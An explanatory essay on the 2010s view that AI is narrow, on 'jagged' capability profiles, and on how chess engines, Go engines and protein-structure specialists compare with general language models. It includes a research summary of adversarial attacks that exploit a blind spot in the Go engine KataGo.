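# Jagged capabilities and specialist AI systems: what the view of AI as narrow got right, and what it means for risk

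## What did the view of AI as narrow claim?

In the 2010s, many artificial intelligence researchers held that AI was narrow. On this narrowness view, a program might beat the best people at one task, but it could do nothing else, and its skill did not carry over to neighbouring tasks. Its success also gave little reason to worry about machines with general intelligence.

The view of AI as narrow described the AI of its time fairly well. Almost every famous program of the decade was a specialist system, a program built or trained for one task or one kind of data. The best-known systems of the 2020s are general models, which learn from a broad body of data and can then do many tasks without being rebuilt. These are usually large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

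### The systems behind the view

Most of these specialist systems were neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of simple units with adjustable connections between them. During training, the network receives an example, a second program compares its output with the right answer, and the connections change slightly to reduce the error. Deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, took off in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) reported in *Deep Learning* that the network had 60 million parameters (the adjustable numbers) and was trained on roughly a million distinct pictures in about a thousand categories. It could only sort pictures into those categories and could not take in or answer questions about them.

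Games attracted more attention. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a program from the London company DeepMind that learned to play seven Atari 2600 games from the image on the screen. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that bring reward, in this case points. Its neural network took in the last four frames and estimated the future score for each action the player could take next. During training, the program usually picked the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picked a random one so that it kept exploring. It outperformed all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. By 2015 DeepMind had extended the method to 49 games. In more than half of them, it reached over 75% of the level of a professional games tester, on a scale where random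 play scores 0% and the tester 100% (Kumaran and Hassabis, *From Pixels to Actions*, 2015).

DeepMind used the same network design and settings for all 49 games, but it trained a new network for each one, so the network that had learned Pong could play only Pong. As Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, "the learning algorithm is general, but each solution is not".

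AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was a specialist too. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) pointed out that it ran on many machines and had a team of more than 100 scientists behind it. He wrote that neither AlphaGo nor Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could adapt to a small change in the rules, as a good human player can.

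### Brooks and Marcus

Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote his 2017 essay to explain why people kept making wrong predictions about AI. Of the seven mistakes he listed, the most relevant here is confusing performance, which is how well someone does a particular task, with competence, the wider ability that an observer infers from it. With people, the inference usually works. Someone who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park will know what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw one, and whether a three-month-old can play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the same caption but answer none of those questions. Brooks argued that people who heard of such a caption badly misjudged the machine's abilities because they assumed it knew everything a human captioner would know.

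He also had an engineering reason for thinking AI was narrow. A person can take up a new subject without being redesigned, but machine learning as he knew it required researchers to prepare the data, write special code for the input and devise "a custom learning structure for each new problem domain".

Brooks concluded from this that fears of runaway AI were misplaced, as he had argued before. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, blamed those fears on "category errors in fungibility of capabilities", meaning that people treated a machine's skill at one thing as though it could be exchanged for skill at another. He compared them to someone who sees a more efficient combustion engine and expects warp drive to follow shortly. The 2017 essay also gave reasons for calm that were unrelated to narrowness. Brooks thought that a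 machine clever enough to subvert human society would also understand the trouble it was causing, and that factories and other physical systems take decades to change in any case. He thought general AI was possible, but much further off than most commentators believed.

Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning. The closest to Brooks's complaint is weak transfer, the failure to apply what a system has learned in one situation to another. One of his examples was the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Kumaran and Hassabis had praised the DeepMind network for a far-sighted strategy of digging a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball could bounce around behind the bricks. Marcus denied that the network had any concept of a tunnel or a wall. He cited tests by researchers at the company Vicarious, in which a more efficient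 successor to DeepMind's system failed when they altered the game slightly, for instance by changing the height of the paddle or putting a wall in the middle of the screen. He found the same weakness in programs that answer questions about a passage of text. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to the passages, the average accuracy of sixteen such models fell from 75% to 36%.

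Marcus attributed these failures to the way networks generalise. In his account, they interpolate between examples they have seen but do not extrapolate to cases outside that range. He had tested this in 1997 by training small networks to return whatever number they were given. He wrote the numbers in binary and used only even numbers for training. The networks then handled some even numbers that were not in the training set but failed on all the odd ones, returning 14, for example, when the input was 15. They failed because even numbers in binary always end in 0, so no training example had required a 1 in the last place. Marcus believed that the much larger networks of 2018 had the same fault, and he wanted to combine them with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

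Marcus also set a standard for generality that the Atari results did not meet. Practice at one shooting game should make a system better at another with quite different images, so a system that learns many games separately would not qualify. He wrote almost nothing about catastrophic risk, beyond an aside that apocalyptic fears still seemed to be science fiction. He worried instead that hype would end in a collapse of funding and that the field would get stuck on one family of methods. The inference from "AI is narrow" to "AI is not dangerous" therefore comes much more from Brooks than from Marcus.

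### Four claims

The narrowness view combines four claims that people usually made together:

1. Every task needs its own system.
2. The best performance on a task comes from a system built for that task.
3. Success on one task does not predict success on a similar one.
4. Risk from general AI is therefore remote.

Each of the first three claims could be true or false without the others. A program might attempt every task and still lose to a specialist at each one, as a decathlete loses to a sprinter over 100 metres. It might also do very well on a hundred tasks and then fail at one that closely resembles one of them. The conclusion about risk follows only with a further premise about the abilities a dangerous system would need, for example that it would need broad and fairly even competence.

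In the 2010s the evidence tended to support several of the claims at once, which made them hard to tell apart. In early 2018, the best single network trained on 57 Atari games reached a median score of only 59.7%, where 0% is random play and 100% is human play. Networks trained on just one game did far better. This looked like evidence both that each task needs its own system and that purpose-built systems perform better than general ones.

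Hessel and colleagues traced much of the shortfall to differences in the games' rewards. The games compete for one network's limited capacity, and those with large or frequent rewards have the most influence on its training, so it neglects the others. Their remedy, PopArt, keeps a running average and spread of the returns in each game and uses them to rescale the training signal, which gives every game a similar influence. With this change, a single network reached a median of 110%, and it had to identify each game from the screen. The difference was larger when the researchers trained on the games' raw scores instead of cutting all rewards to a standard size, as earlier work had done. The older method's median fell to 0.3%, while the PopArt network scored 107%. A single system could now play 57 games at a median above the human level, but it had practised all of them, so the result did not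 address Marcus's complaint about transfer.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, disproved the claim that every task needs its own system. A large language model is first trained to predict the next word in a text. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay on the strengths and failures of such models, put GPT-3 at about 175 billion parameters, nearly 3,000 times as many as the image network of 2012 had. Since people can describe most office and school tasks in words, a user could type an instruction or a few worked examples and have the same network translate a sentence, summarise an article or write a short program. Nobody had to collect a new data set or train a new network for each request. ChatGPT brought this to the general public at the end of 2022, and people soon used it to write essays, rap lyrics, homework and peer reviews of scientific papers.

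After the word-prediction stage, developers train their models further on conversation, following instructions, code and mathematics, so some of the models' breadth comes from deliberate teaching. But this extra training all goes into one model, whereas the researchers of 2015 would have built a separate program for each purpose. Later general models accept images as well as text, and a single model can caption Brooks's photograph and then answer his questions about the Frisbee. It can also suggest how to free a rope from the spokes of a bicycle. Marcus had offered this as an example of a problem whose answer no training set would supply.

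The other three claims are still in dispute.

### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

The capability profile of a system that can attempt many tasks is its level of performance on each of a chosen set of them. Jaggedness is the unevenness of that profile compared with the human one, with the system far above people on some tasks and below them on others. People are also better at some things than at others, so a machine whose strengths and weaknesses followed the usual human pattern would not count as jagged, however uneven it was.

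Researchers noticed that AI capabilities were uneven before anyone called them jagged. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers at an adult level, and difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, recalled the shock of the early 1970s, when researchers first attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec's explanation was that seeing and moving feel effortless to us because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve them, whereas abstract thought feels hard because it is recent, though it may not be hard in itself. Erdil (2024), in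 *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, compared multiplying ten-digit numbers, which people struggle to do in their heads, with drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which they find easy. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at finding the cats until the 2010s.

Moravec compared reasoning with perception and movement, which are broad kinds of ability. The word "jagged" describes finer differences, between tasks that look alike. In *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) traced the word to a September 2023 paper about an experiment with management consultants, in which Ethan Mollick and his co-authors wrote of a "jagged technological frontier". In a passage reprinted by NAB Show, a broadcasting trade event, Mollick described the frontier as an invisible wall. AI can do the tasks inside the wall and struggles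 with those outside, and two tasks that seem equally hard, such as writing a sonnet and writing a poem of exactly 50 words, may fall on different sides.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, used the phrase "jagged intelligence" in a post on 25 July 2024. His example was a leading language model that could solve complex mathematical problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 was larger. Mollick replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across the term before. Metz (2026) recounted in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* that Karpathy contrasted such models with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. Brooks had relied on the same correlation to explain why we can judge a stranger's competence from a single performance.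 Metz reported that by April 2026, many of the weaknesses that Karpathy and others had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were gone.

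## Do chess and Go engines still beat general models?

Chess engines still beat general models by a wide margin. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the August 2025 post that launched a public series of games between language models, Google wrote that specialised programs such as the chess engine Stockfish "would beat every frontier model without a doubt". Language models have improved since then, but the best ratings from late 2026 still put them far below the engines. There is no good measurement of how well general models play Go. The second claim of the narrowness view, that the best performance comes from a system built for the task, therefore still holds at least in chess. However, the strongest Go programs have surprising weaknesses that years of work have not removed.

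### How an engine and a language model pick a move

A chess engine has two parts, an evaluation and a search. The evaluation estimates who is winning in a given position. The search tries out moves on an internal board, then the opponent's replies, then the answers to those replies, and evaluates the position at the end of each line. The engine then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best option, and plays the move with the best outcome.

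Programmers used to write the evaluation by hand. Most modern engines have replaced it with a small neural network and kept the same kind of search (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*). Stockfish works this way, and *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) put its speed at millions of positions per second. DeepMind's AlphaZero introduced a different design in 2017, which the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero copies. The network in this design is larger and slower, and has two outputs: an evaluation of the position and a probability for each possible next move. The search spends most of its time on the moves with high probabilities, so it needs to examine far fewer positions.

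Leela plays against itself, typically searching hundreds of positions before each move. The developers then train its network to predict the moves this search produced and the result of the game. A better network makes the next search stronger, which produces better training examples.

Leela can now start without a rook, one of the most valuable pieces, and still beat top grandmasters at fast chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) counted Leela's blitz games since February 2025 against identified grandmasters in the world's top 50, most of them with three minutes per player and two extra seconds a move. Without the rook, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. People do much better against it when they have time to think. At 90 minutes per player, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of only 2166, compared with 2714 in the blitz games.

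A language model receives the position as text, usually in FEN, a one-line code that lists the pieces row by row, sometimes with a drawing of the board in letters and the moves played so far. The model writes out its reasoning, often naming a few candidate moves and likely replies, and ends with a move such as "e2e4". Unlike an engine, it has no internal board with rules that update the position after each move, so it has to keep track of the pieces as it writes. It can name an illegal move, which an engine cannot do because its search generates only legal ones.

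Models can also call a chess engine or write one, but the ratings below are for native skill, what they can do by themselves.

### Elo ratings and the Queen experiment

Chess players and programs compare their strength through Elo ratings. If player A has the rating Ra and player B has Rb, the formula for A's expected score is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. An expected score differs from the chance of winning because draws count towards it, so 0.75 could mean three wins in four games or two wins and two draws. The formula can also convert a score into a rating difference. Leela scored 75% in its blitz games without a rook, against opponents who averaged 2714. That score corresponds to a lead of about 195 points, so the project put Leela's performance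 at 2909.

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rated general models and a chess specialist on one scale. The three Princeton researchers had built Queen, a 4-billion-parameter language model that contains part of a chess engine. Each system played 32 games, four against each of eight weakened engines, and the researchers fitted the results to the rating scale of Lichess, a free chess website. The table gives the ratings and the expected scores that follow from the formula. The figure for Leela's network alone comes from a news report on the paper, Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026).

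| Player | Rating | Queen's expected score against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's network alone | 2987 | 16% |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 | 45% |
| Queen | 2697 | – |
| Median FIDE Master (a lower title) | 2470 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 99% |

Queen leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 2697 − 2071 = 626 points. Its expected score against Sol is therefore about 97%, or 1/1.027, since 10^(−626/400) is about 0.027. With only 32 games per system, luck could easily move a rating by a hundred points, so Queen's 33-point deficit to the median grandmaster means very little, but its lead of nearly 500 points over Gemini is too large to be luck.

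Stockfish rated 2085 when the researchers let it examine only 100 positions per move, and 2838 when they allowed 3,000. GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cost more than $15 a game, played about as well as the version limited to 100. At its normal speed, Stockfish examines 100 positions in a small fraction of a millisecond.

General models lose so many points partly because a single bad move can undo a good game. Bhaskar and colleagues counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected win rate by at least ten percentage points. On 1,000 positions from human games, GPT-5.6 Sol's first choice avoided a mistake 86.8% of the time, and Queen's 97.1%. If those rates held over 40 moves a side, Sol would make about five mistakes per game and Queen about one.

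Queen itself is a hybrid. Its builders took a network from Leela and joined it to SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model, through extra layers that let the language model read the chess network's internal signals. They then trained it in stages:

1. They drilled the combined model on questions about the board, such as which piece stands on a given square or which captures are legal.
2. They trained it on about 8,400 written analyses by GPT-5.6 Sol. This produced an early version with a rating of 1782.
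3. They had the model analyse the positions after its best three candidate moves, and a second language model merged the three analyses into one. If the merged analysis held up against Stockfish's judgement, it became a new training example. Seven rounds of this raised the rating to 2697.

In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, the final model chose a different move from Leela 538 times. It remained nearly 300 points weaker than the network it was reading, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of putting the network's knowledge into words.

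They also tested how much the Leela network contributed by replacing it with a written list of the pieces and their squares. The language model's rating fell to 514, from 1782 for an early version with the network. They used the early version for comparison because repeating all seven rounds of training without the network would have been expensive. Novaknown compared 514 with the final rating of 2697, which makes the measured loss look much bigger than it was. More training might have recovered some of the difference. The rating of 514 is also imprecise, because they assigned it to a player that lost all 32 games, and such a player could have almost any strength below that of its opponents.

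In the same experiment, the Leela network did not help until the language model had learned to read it through the board drill. When the researchers kept the network but skipped the drill, the rating was again 514. On tactical puzzles, this model's first move avoided a mistake only 1.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the model with the drill but no network and 73.9% for the early version with both.

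### Why ratings from different pools do not compare

The Elo formula depends only on the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating in a pool would not change its predictions. Ratings can be compared only among players who have met one another or the same opponents. The ratings in two pools can drift hundreds of points apart even when the pools share a player.

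A chess network that DeepMind published in 2024 reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) lists the same network at 2299, a figure taken from DeepMind's own tournament between programs. Someone who saw only the two ratings might think they belonged to different programs, one far stronger than the other.

Engine lists calculate Stockfish's ratings from games between programs, under fixed limits on time and hardware, so the difference between one of those ratings and a language model's Lichess-based rating has no clear meaning. Even within the Princeton pool, Stockfish's rating ranged from 1978 to 2838 depending on how many positions it could examine.

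### How well do the newest models play?

The first language models to play chess varied widely in skill. In September 2023 the researcher Nicholas Carlini found that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model built to write ordinary English, could beat him, although GPT-4 could not finish a game against him without making illegal moves. Maxim Saplin then tried several models against a program that picked its moves at random. They never won, even though he offered them a list of the legal moves. Many games reached the 200-move limit and ended as draws, while Stockfish beat the same opponent every time, in 32 moves on average.

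By August 2025, general models could play recognisable chess for part of a game. Google's new platform, Kaggle Game Arena, opened with a knockout tournament between eight of them, and OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final. The Spectator printed one of their games. The opening moves made sense, presumably because the models had seen them many times in training, but on move 12 o3 left its queen to be taken. Four moves later, Grok 4 allowed a knight to attack its king and queen at once. Kelly reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the platform's chess ranking in February 2026, well ahead of the previous generation of Gemini models.

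*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) ran more than 800 games with 13 language models. None could beat Maia-1100, a network that imitates human amateurs, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. Newer models play above that level. The most recent ratings come from a volunteer-run benchmark in which language models play one another and a few programs with known Lichess ratings. The table shows some of its results at the start of December 2026. The amount of reasoning each model could use is in brackets.

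| Model | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | February 2026 | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | November 2025 | 1963 | 1813–2112 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
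| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | July 2026 | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 |

Most of these intervals are wide because the games are expensive to run, but newer models are clearly not always better at chess. These games don't show GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, to be stronger than Gemini 3 Pro, which is ten months older. The 2023 model that beat Carlini is still roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out almost three years later.

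GPT-5.6 Sol also shows the problem with comparing ratings from different pools. It was rated 2071 in the Princeton test and 1587 in this one, though both scales aim to match Lichess ratings. The tests used different opponents, prompts and openings, and it is hard to say which rating is more accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated about the same in both.

The strongest reference opponent on the volunteer benchmark is Eubos, an engine that has a fixed rating of 2357 and is far weaker than Stockfish. Eubos has won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other.

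General models also still attempt illegal moves, which a person rated 2000 would almost never do. GPT-6 Astra's first attempt at a move is legal 99.5% of the time. A player makes about 40 moves in a typical game, so if errors are independent, the model would attempt at least one illegal move in about 18% of such games (1 − 0.995^40). For Claude Fable 5.2, whose first attempts are legal 98.2% of the time, the figure is about 52%. The benchmark allows one retry, so few of these attempts directly lose the game.

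Testing a model on puzzles takes less computation than having it play whole games. In December 2025, the research group Epoch AI published *Chess Puzzles*, a set of 100 computer-generated positions that appear nowhere else, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. The top model at the time solved fewer than 40%. Epoch AI also gave five human players 20 puzzles each. The best two, with US ratings of 2400 and 2035, both solved 75%, and a player rated 1700 solved 47%. These 20 puzzles were somewhat harder than average for AI models, so the comparison, if anything, understates how far ahead the two best players were at the time. But five people is a small sample, and the models have changed since.

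### Training and search matter more than architecture

Large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that can relate every part of its input to every other part. DeepMind's 2024 chess network, the one with two very different ratings, is also a transformer, which is strong evidence that the design can suit chess even though it was made for text.

The Decoder's *Google Deepmind develops grandmaster level chess AI with language model architecture* described how DeepMind trained a transformer to play chess. The researchers collected 10 million games and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning in each position and after each legal move, which gave them about 15 billion data points. They then trained the transformer to predict these estimates. To play, it scores every legal move and picks the highest-scoring one, without considering how the opponent might reply. Playing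 this way, it reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. The largest version has 270 million parameters, about 1/650 as many as GPT-3.

The network does no search during a game, but it learned from evaluations that Stockfish produced by searching. In effect, it stores a compressed version of the results of those searches. Nobody trains a general model on anything like 15 billion labelled chess positions. Most of the chess in its training data is what people have written about the game, and the developer decides how much of that to include.

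Chess training also helps ordinary language models. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, specifically for chess, and it performed nearly as well as reasoning models many times its size. Queen's rating rose by 915 points over seven rounds of training, with no change to its design.

The effect of search is just as large. In the Princeton test, Stockfish gained 860 points when its limit rose from 10 to 3,000 positions per move and its evaluation stayed the same. A language model can do something similar, though far more slowly, by writing out moves and replies before it decides. On the volunteer benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash is rated 328 when it does almost no reasoning, slightly below the 400 assigned to a player that moves at random. With a medium amount of reasoning, it reaches 1866. These ratings come from 20 and 27 games, but the 1,500-point gap is far outside the margin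 of error. Part of the gain may come from keeping better track of the pieces, since the share of its moves that are legal also rises from 92% to 98%.

Architecture makes some difference. Monroe and colleagues designed a chess transformer that takes each of the 64 squares as a separate input and learns which squares are connected by the way the pieces move. Without search, it was rated 2374, against 2299 for DeepMind's largest network, and needed less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. It also added more than 100 points to the full Leela engine, which went on to beat Stockfish in the final of a 32-engine cup and win two other tournaments that Stockfish also entered. A hundred points is a lot among top engines, where a major release rarely gains more than 50, but it is small compared with the effects of training and search.

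Chess is therefore poor evidence of a permanent limit on general models. They play worse than engines mainly because they have had little training in the game and can examine very few positions in the time available. A developer who cared enough could probably close much of the gap, though the result might resemble DeepMind's specialist network more than a model that got better at chess by getting better at everything.

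### Go, and the attacks on KataGo

Go engines have been stronger than the best people since AlphaGo, and nothing suggests that a general model without tools comes near them. The size of the gap is unknown because no rating of general models at Go is based on enough games against opponents of known strength, as the chess ratings are. Google named Go in 2025 as one of the next games for its Arena, but when it expanded the platform in February 2026, it added poker and the party game Werewolf, which test bluffing and reasoning with incomplete information.

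Researchers know much more about the engines' weak spots. KataGo, an open-source program, combines a network with search much as AlphaZero does, and plays far above human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman. The attacker was not good at Go in general, and even human amateurs could beat it.

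Its main trick is to lead KataGo into building a ring-shaped group around some of the attacker's stones, then surround the ring from outside. In Go, a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, though a competent human player would notice the danger many moves earlier. Such rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo had probably encountered few of them in training, even over millions of games against itself.

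People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a co-author of the paper, learned it from the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 online games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play. The method also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never practised on, which makes it unlikely that the fault was a simple bug in KataGo.

Several attempts to repair the weakness have failed. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each time training a new attacker against the improved program:

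- KataGo's developers had added positions with the ring trick to its training. The new attacker won 91% of its games.
- The researchers alternated for several rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. A fresh attacker still won 81%.
- They replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, in case the fault lay in the architecture. The attacker won 78%.

Some of the defended programs resisted the original attack, but most of the new attackers succeeded with variations on the same ring. The extra training had therefore taught KataGo to handle particular examples without giving it a reliable way to judge whether a ring-shaped group is safe. Marcus made a similar point about the Atari network and its tunnel, and here the program was one that no human could beat in an ordinary game. KataGo's weakness shows only against an opponent who knows how to exploit it, whereas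 a language model that blunders its queen will lose to any decent player.

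## Where do specialists still lead outside games, and where have general models overtaken them?

Outside games, purpose-built systems perform best in only some fields. They still clearly lead at predicting the shapes of proteins and the weather, and the evidence for them is stronger in breast cancer screening. General models have overtaken them in competitive programming, mathematics and the analysis of financial text, all fields where people mostly do the work in writing.

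### How AlphaFold turns a sequence into a structure

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. Biologists call each link a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can cheaply read the sequence of residues from a gene, but measuring the shape can take months or years of laboratory work, so they have long tried to calculate the shape from the sequence.

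Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, described two older approaches. One simulated the physical forces within the protein, which takes too much computation even for moderately large proteins. The other looked for clues in the protein's evolutionary history. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on evolutionary clues and uses a neural network to interpret them. It works in five steps:

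1. It searches databases for similar proteins, many of them from other species, and lines them up in a table with one row per protein and one column per position. As *Starting at Go*, a commentary on the history of the problem, explained, residues that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution. If a mutation makes one residue bulkier, for example, the protein may work only if its neighbour becomes smaller. Two columns that change together therefore suggest that the residues are in contact.
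2. It sets up a second table, with a row and a column for every residue. The entry for residues i and j is a list of numbers that represents what the network has worked out about how they are placed relative to each other.
3. It refines both tables together in 48 rounds, passing information back and forth between them. To update the entry for i and j, it also looks at each third residue k. The three distances have to form a triangle, so if i and j are both close to k, they cannot be far from each other.
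4. The structure module turns the tables into a shape. It treats each residue as a small rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them over eight rounds.
5. It feeds the result back into the network, usually three more times, and estimates how reliable the position of each residue is.

DeepMind trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held about 170,000 measured structures at the time.

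The related sequences can make a large difference. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, tested OpenDDE, a recent specialist, on 334 proteins. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.938 with the related sequences and 0.438 without them.

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It processes the aligned sequences less and relies mainly on the table of pairs. A diffusion module replaces the structure module. In training, the network learned to remove random noise that the researchers had added to the known positions of atoms. To predict a structure, it starts from a random cloud of atoms and removes noise step by step, guided by the table of pairs. It places every atom directly, so it doesn't need separate geometric rules for each type of molecule.

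Different random starts can lead to different structures, so users often generate many and keep the one with the highest confidence score. The program can also wrongly produce a neat shape for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape.

### The CASP results and the newer specialists

AlphaFold 2 became famous through CASP, a protein structure prediction contest held every two years. The organisers collect structures that laboratories have measured, or are about to measure, but have not yet released. They send the sequences to entrants, who usually have three weeks to respond, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the targets are on average harder to predict than a randomly chosen new structure from the Protein Data Bank.

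The main CASP score, GDT_TS, averages the shares of residues that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.88 out of 1 over 96 targets, with a typical error of about 1.5 Å along the protein's backbone, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*. Jumper and his co-authors reported a median error of 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. Their figure is lower than 1.5 Å partly because it leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of residues in each protein.

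The 2024 contest, CASP16, drew 110 research groups and more than 128,000 submissions. Its overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, described AlphaFold 2 as having largely solved structure prediction for single protein chains. Attention has since moved to harder targets, such as complexes of several molecules. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found that AlphaFold 3 did slightly better on protein complexes than methods based on AlphaFold 2, but the advantage disappeared when groups had AlphaFold 2 generate very large numbers of candidate structures.

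Specialists have continued to improve. In 2026 Biohub, a biomedical research organisation, released ESMFold2, which builds on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. The language model learns evolutionary patterns in training, so ESMFold2 often doesn't need to search for related sequences. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* (2026) compared ESMFold2 with AlphaFold 3 on complexes of an antibody and its target. ESMFold2 produced an acceptable prediction for 50% of them from the sequences alone, and AlphaFold 3 for 47% with related sequences. Each figure has a margin of error of two points, so ESMFold2's lead is narrow at best. When ESMFold2 generated 1,000 candidates for each complex and chose among them, its success rate rose to 65%. The best specialists therefore still fail on many antibodies, although they are far ahead of general models on single chains.

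### General models on the same task

Liu, Shi and their co-authors also tested four general models directly, without access to tools. They asked each model for the coordinates of the alpha carbon atom in every residue. These atoms together trace the path of the protein chain. The test covered 180 proteins of up to 300 residues, 60 from each of three collections.

The researchers used the TM-score, which for a protein with L residues is

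TM = (1/L) × Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of residue i after the two structures are aligned as well as possible. The scale d₀ depends on the protein's length L, with d₀ = 1.24 × ∛(L − 15) − 1.8. For a protein of 150 residues, d₀ is about 4.6 Å, and the score would be 0.90 if every residue were off by 1.5 Å and about 0.2 if they were all off by 9 Å. A score above 0.5 usually means the overall fold is right.

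| System | FoldBench | CASP16 | Recent Protein Data Bank entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Random walk | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| ESMFold | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The general models did only slightly better than a random walk, a chain that takes each step in a random direction, although they almost always returned a file in the right format. ESMFold, the 2022 predecessor of ESMFold2, also works from a single sequence, so its lead does not come from access to related proteins. The test used only one prompt, and others might have raised the general models' scores somewhat, but the gap is very large.

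As in chess, a language model can do much better with the right training. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on about 1.6 million protein structures, many of them AlphaFold predictions. They left the original network unchanged and added about 700 million parameters. A separate protein model first converts each residue into numbers. Qwen's layers then process the whole chain twice, and a very simple final layer converts the result into coordinates.

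RumiFold scored 0.840 on all 334 FoldBench proteins, compared with 0.832 for a version of the specialist SimpleFold of similar trained size. SimpleFold was slightly better at local detail and on two other collections screened to remove close relatives of the training proteins. The strongest specialists remain well ahead, with OpenDDE scoring 0.938 on the same 334 proteins.

RumiFold's success suggests that the transformer design of language models is not a major obstacle to predicting protein structures. Lu and colleagues also found that Qwen's earlier training on text helped it learn the task, compared with starting from shuffled or random weights. But the protein model that prepares the input already contains a lot of biological knowledge, so the result does not show that a language model could learn the task equally well without it.

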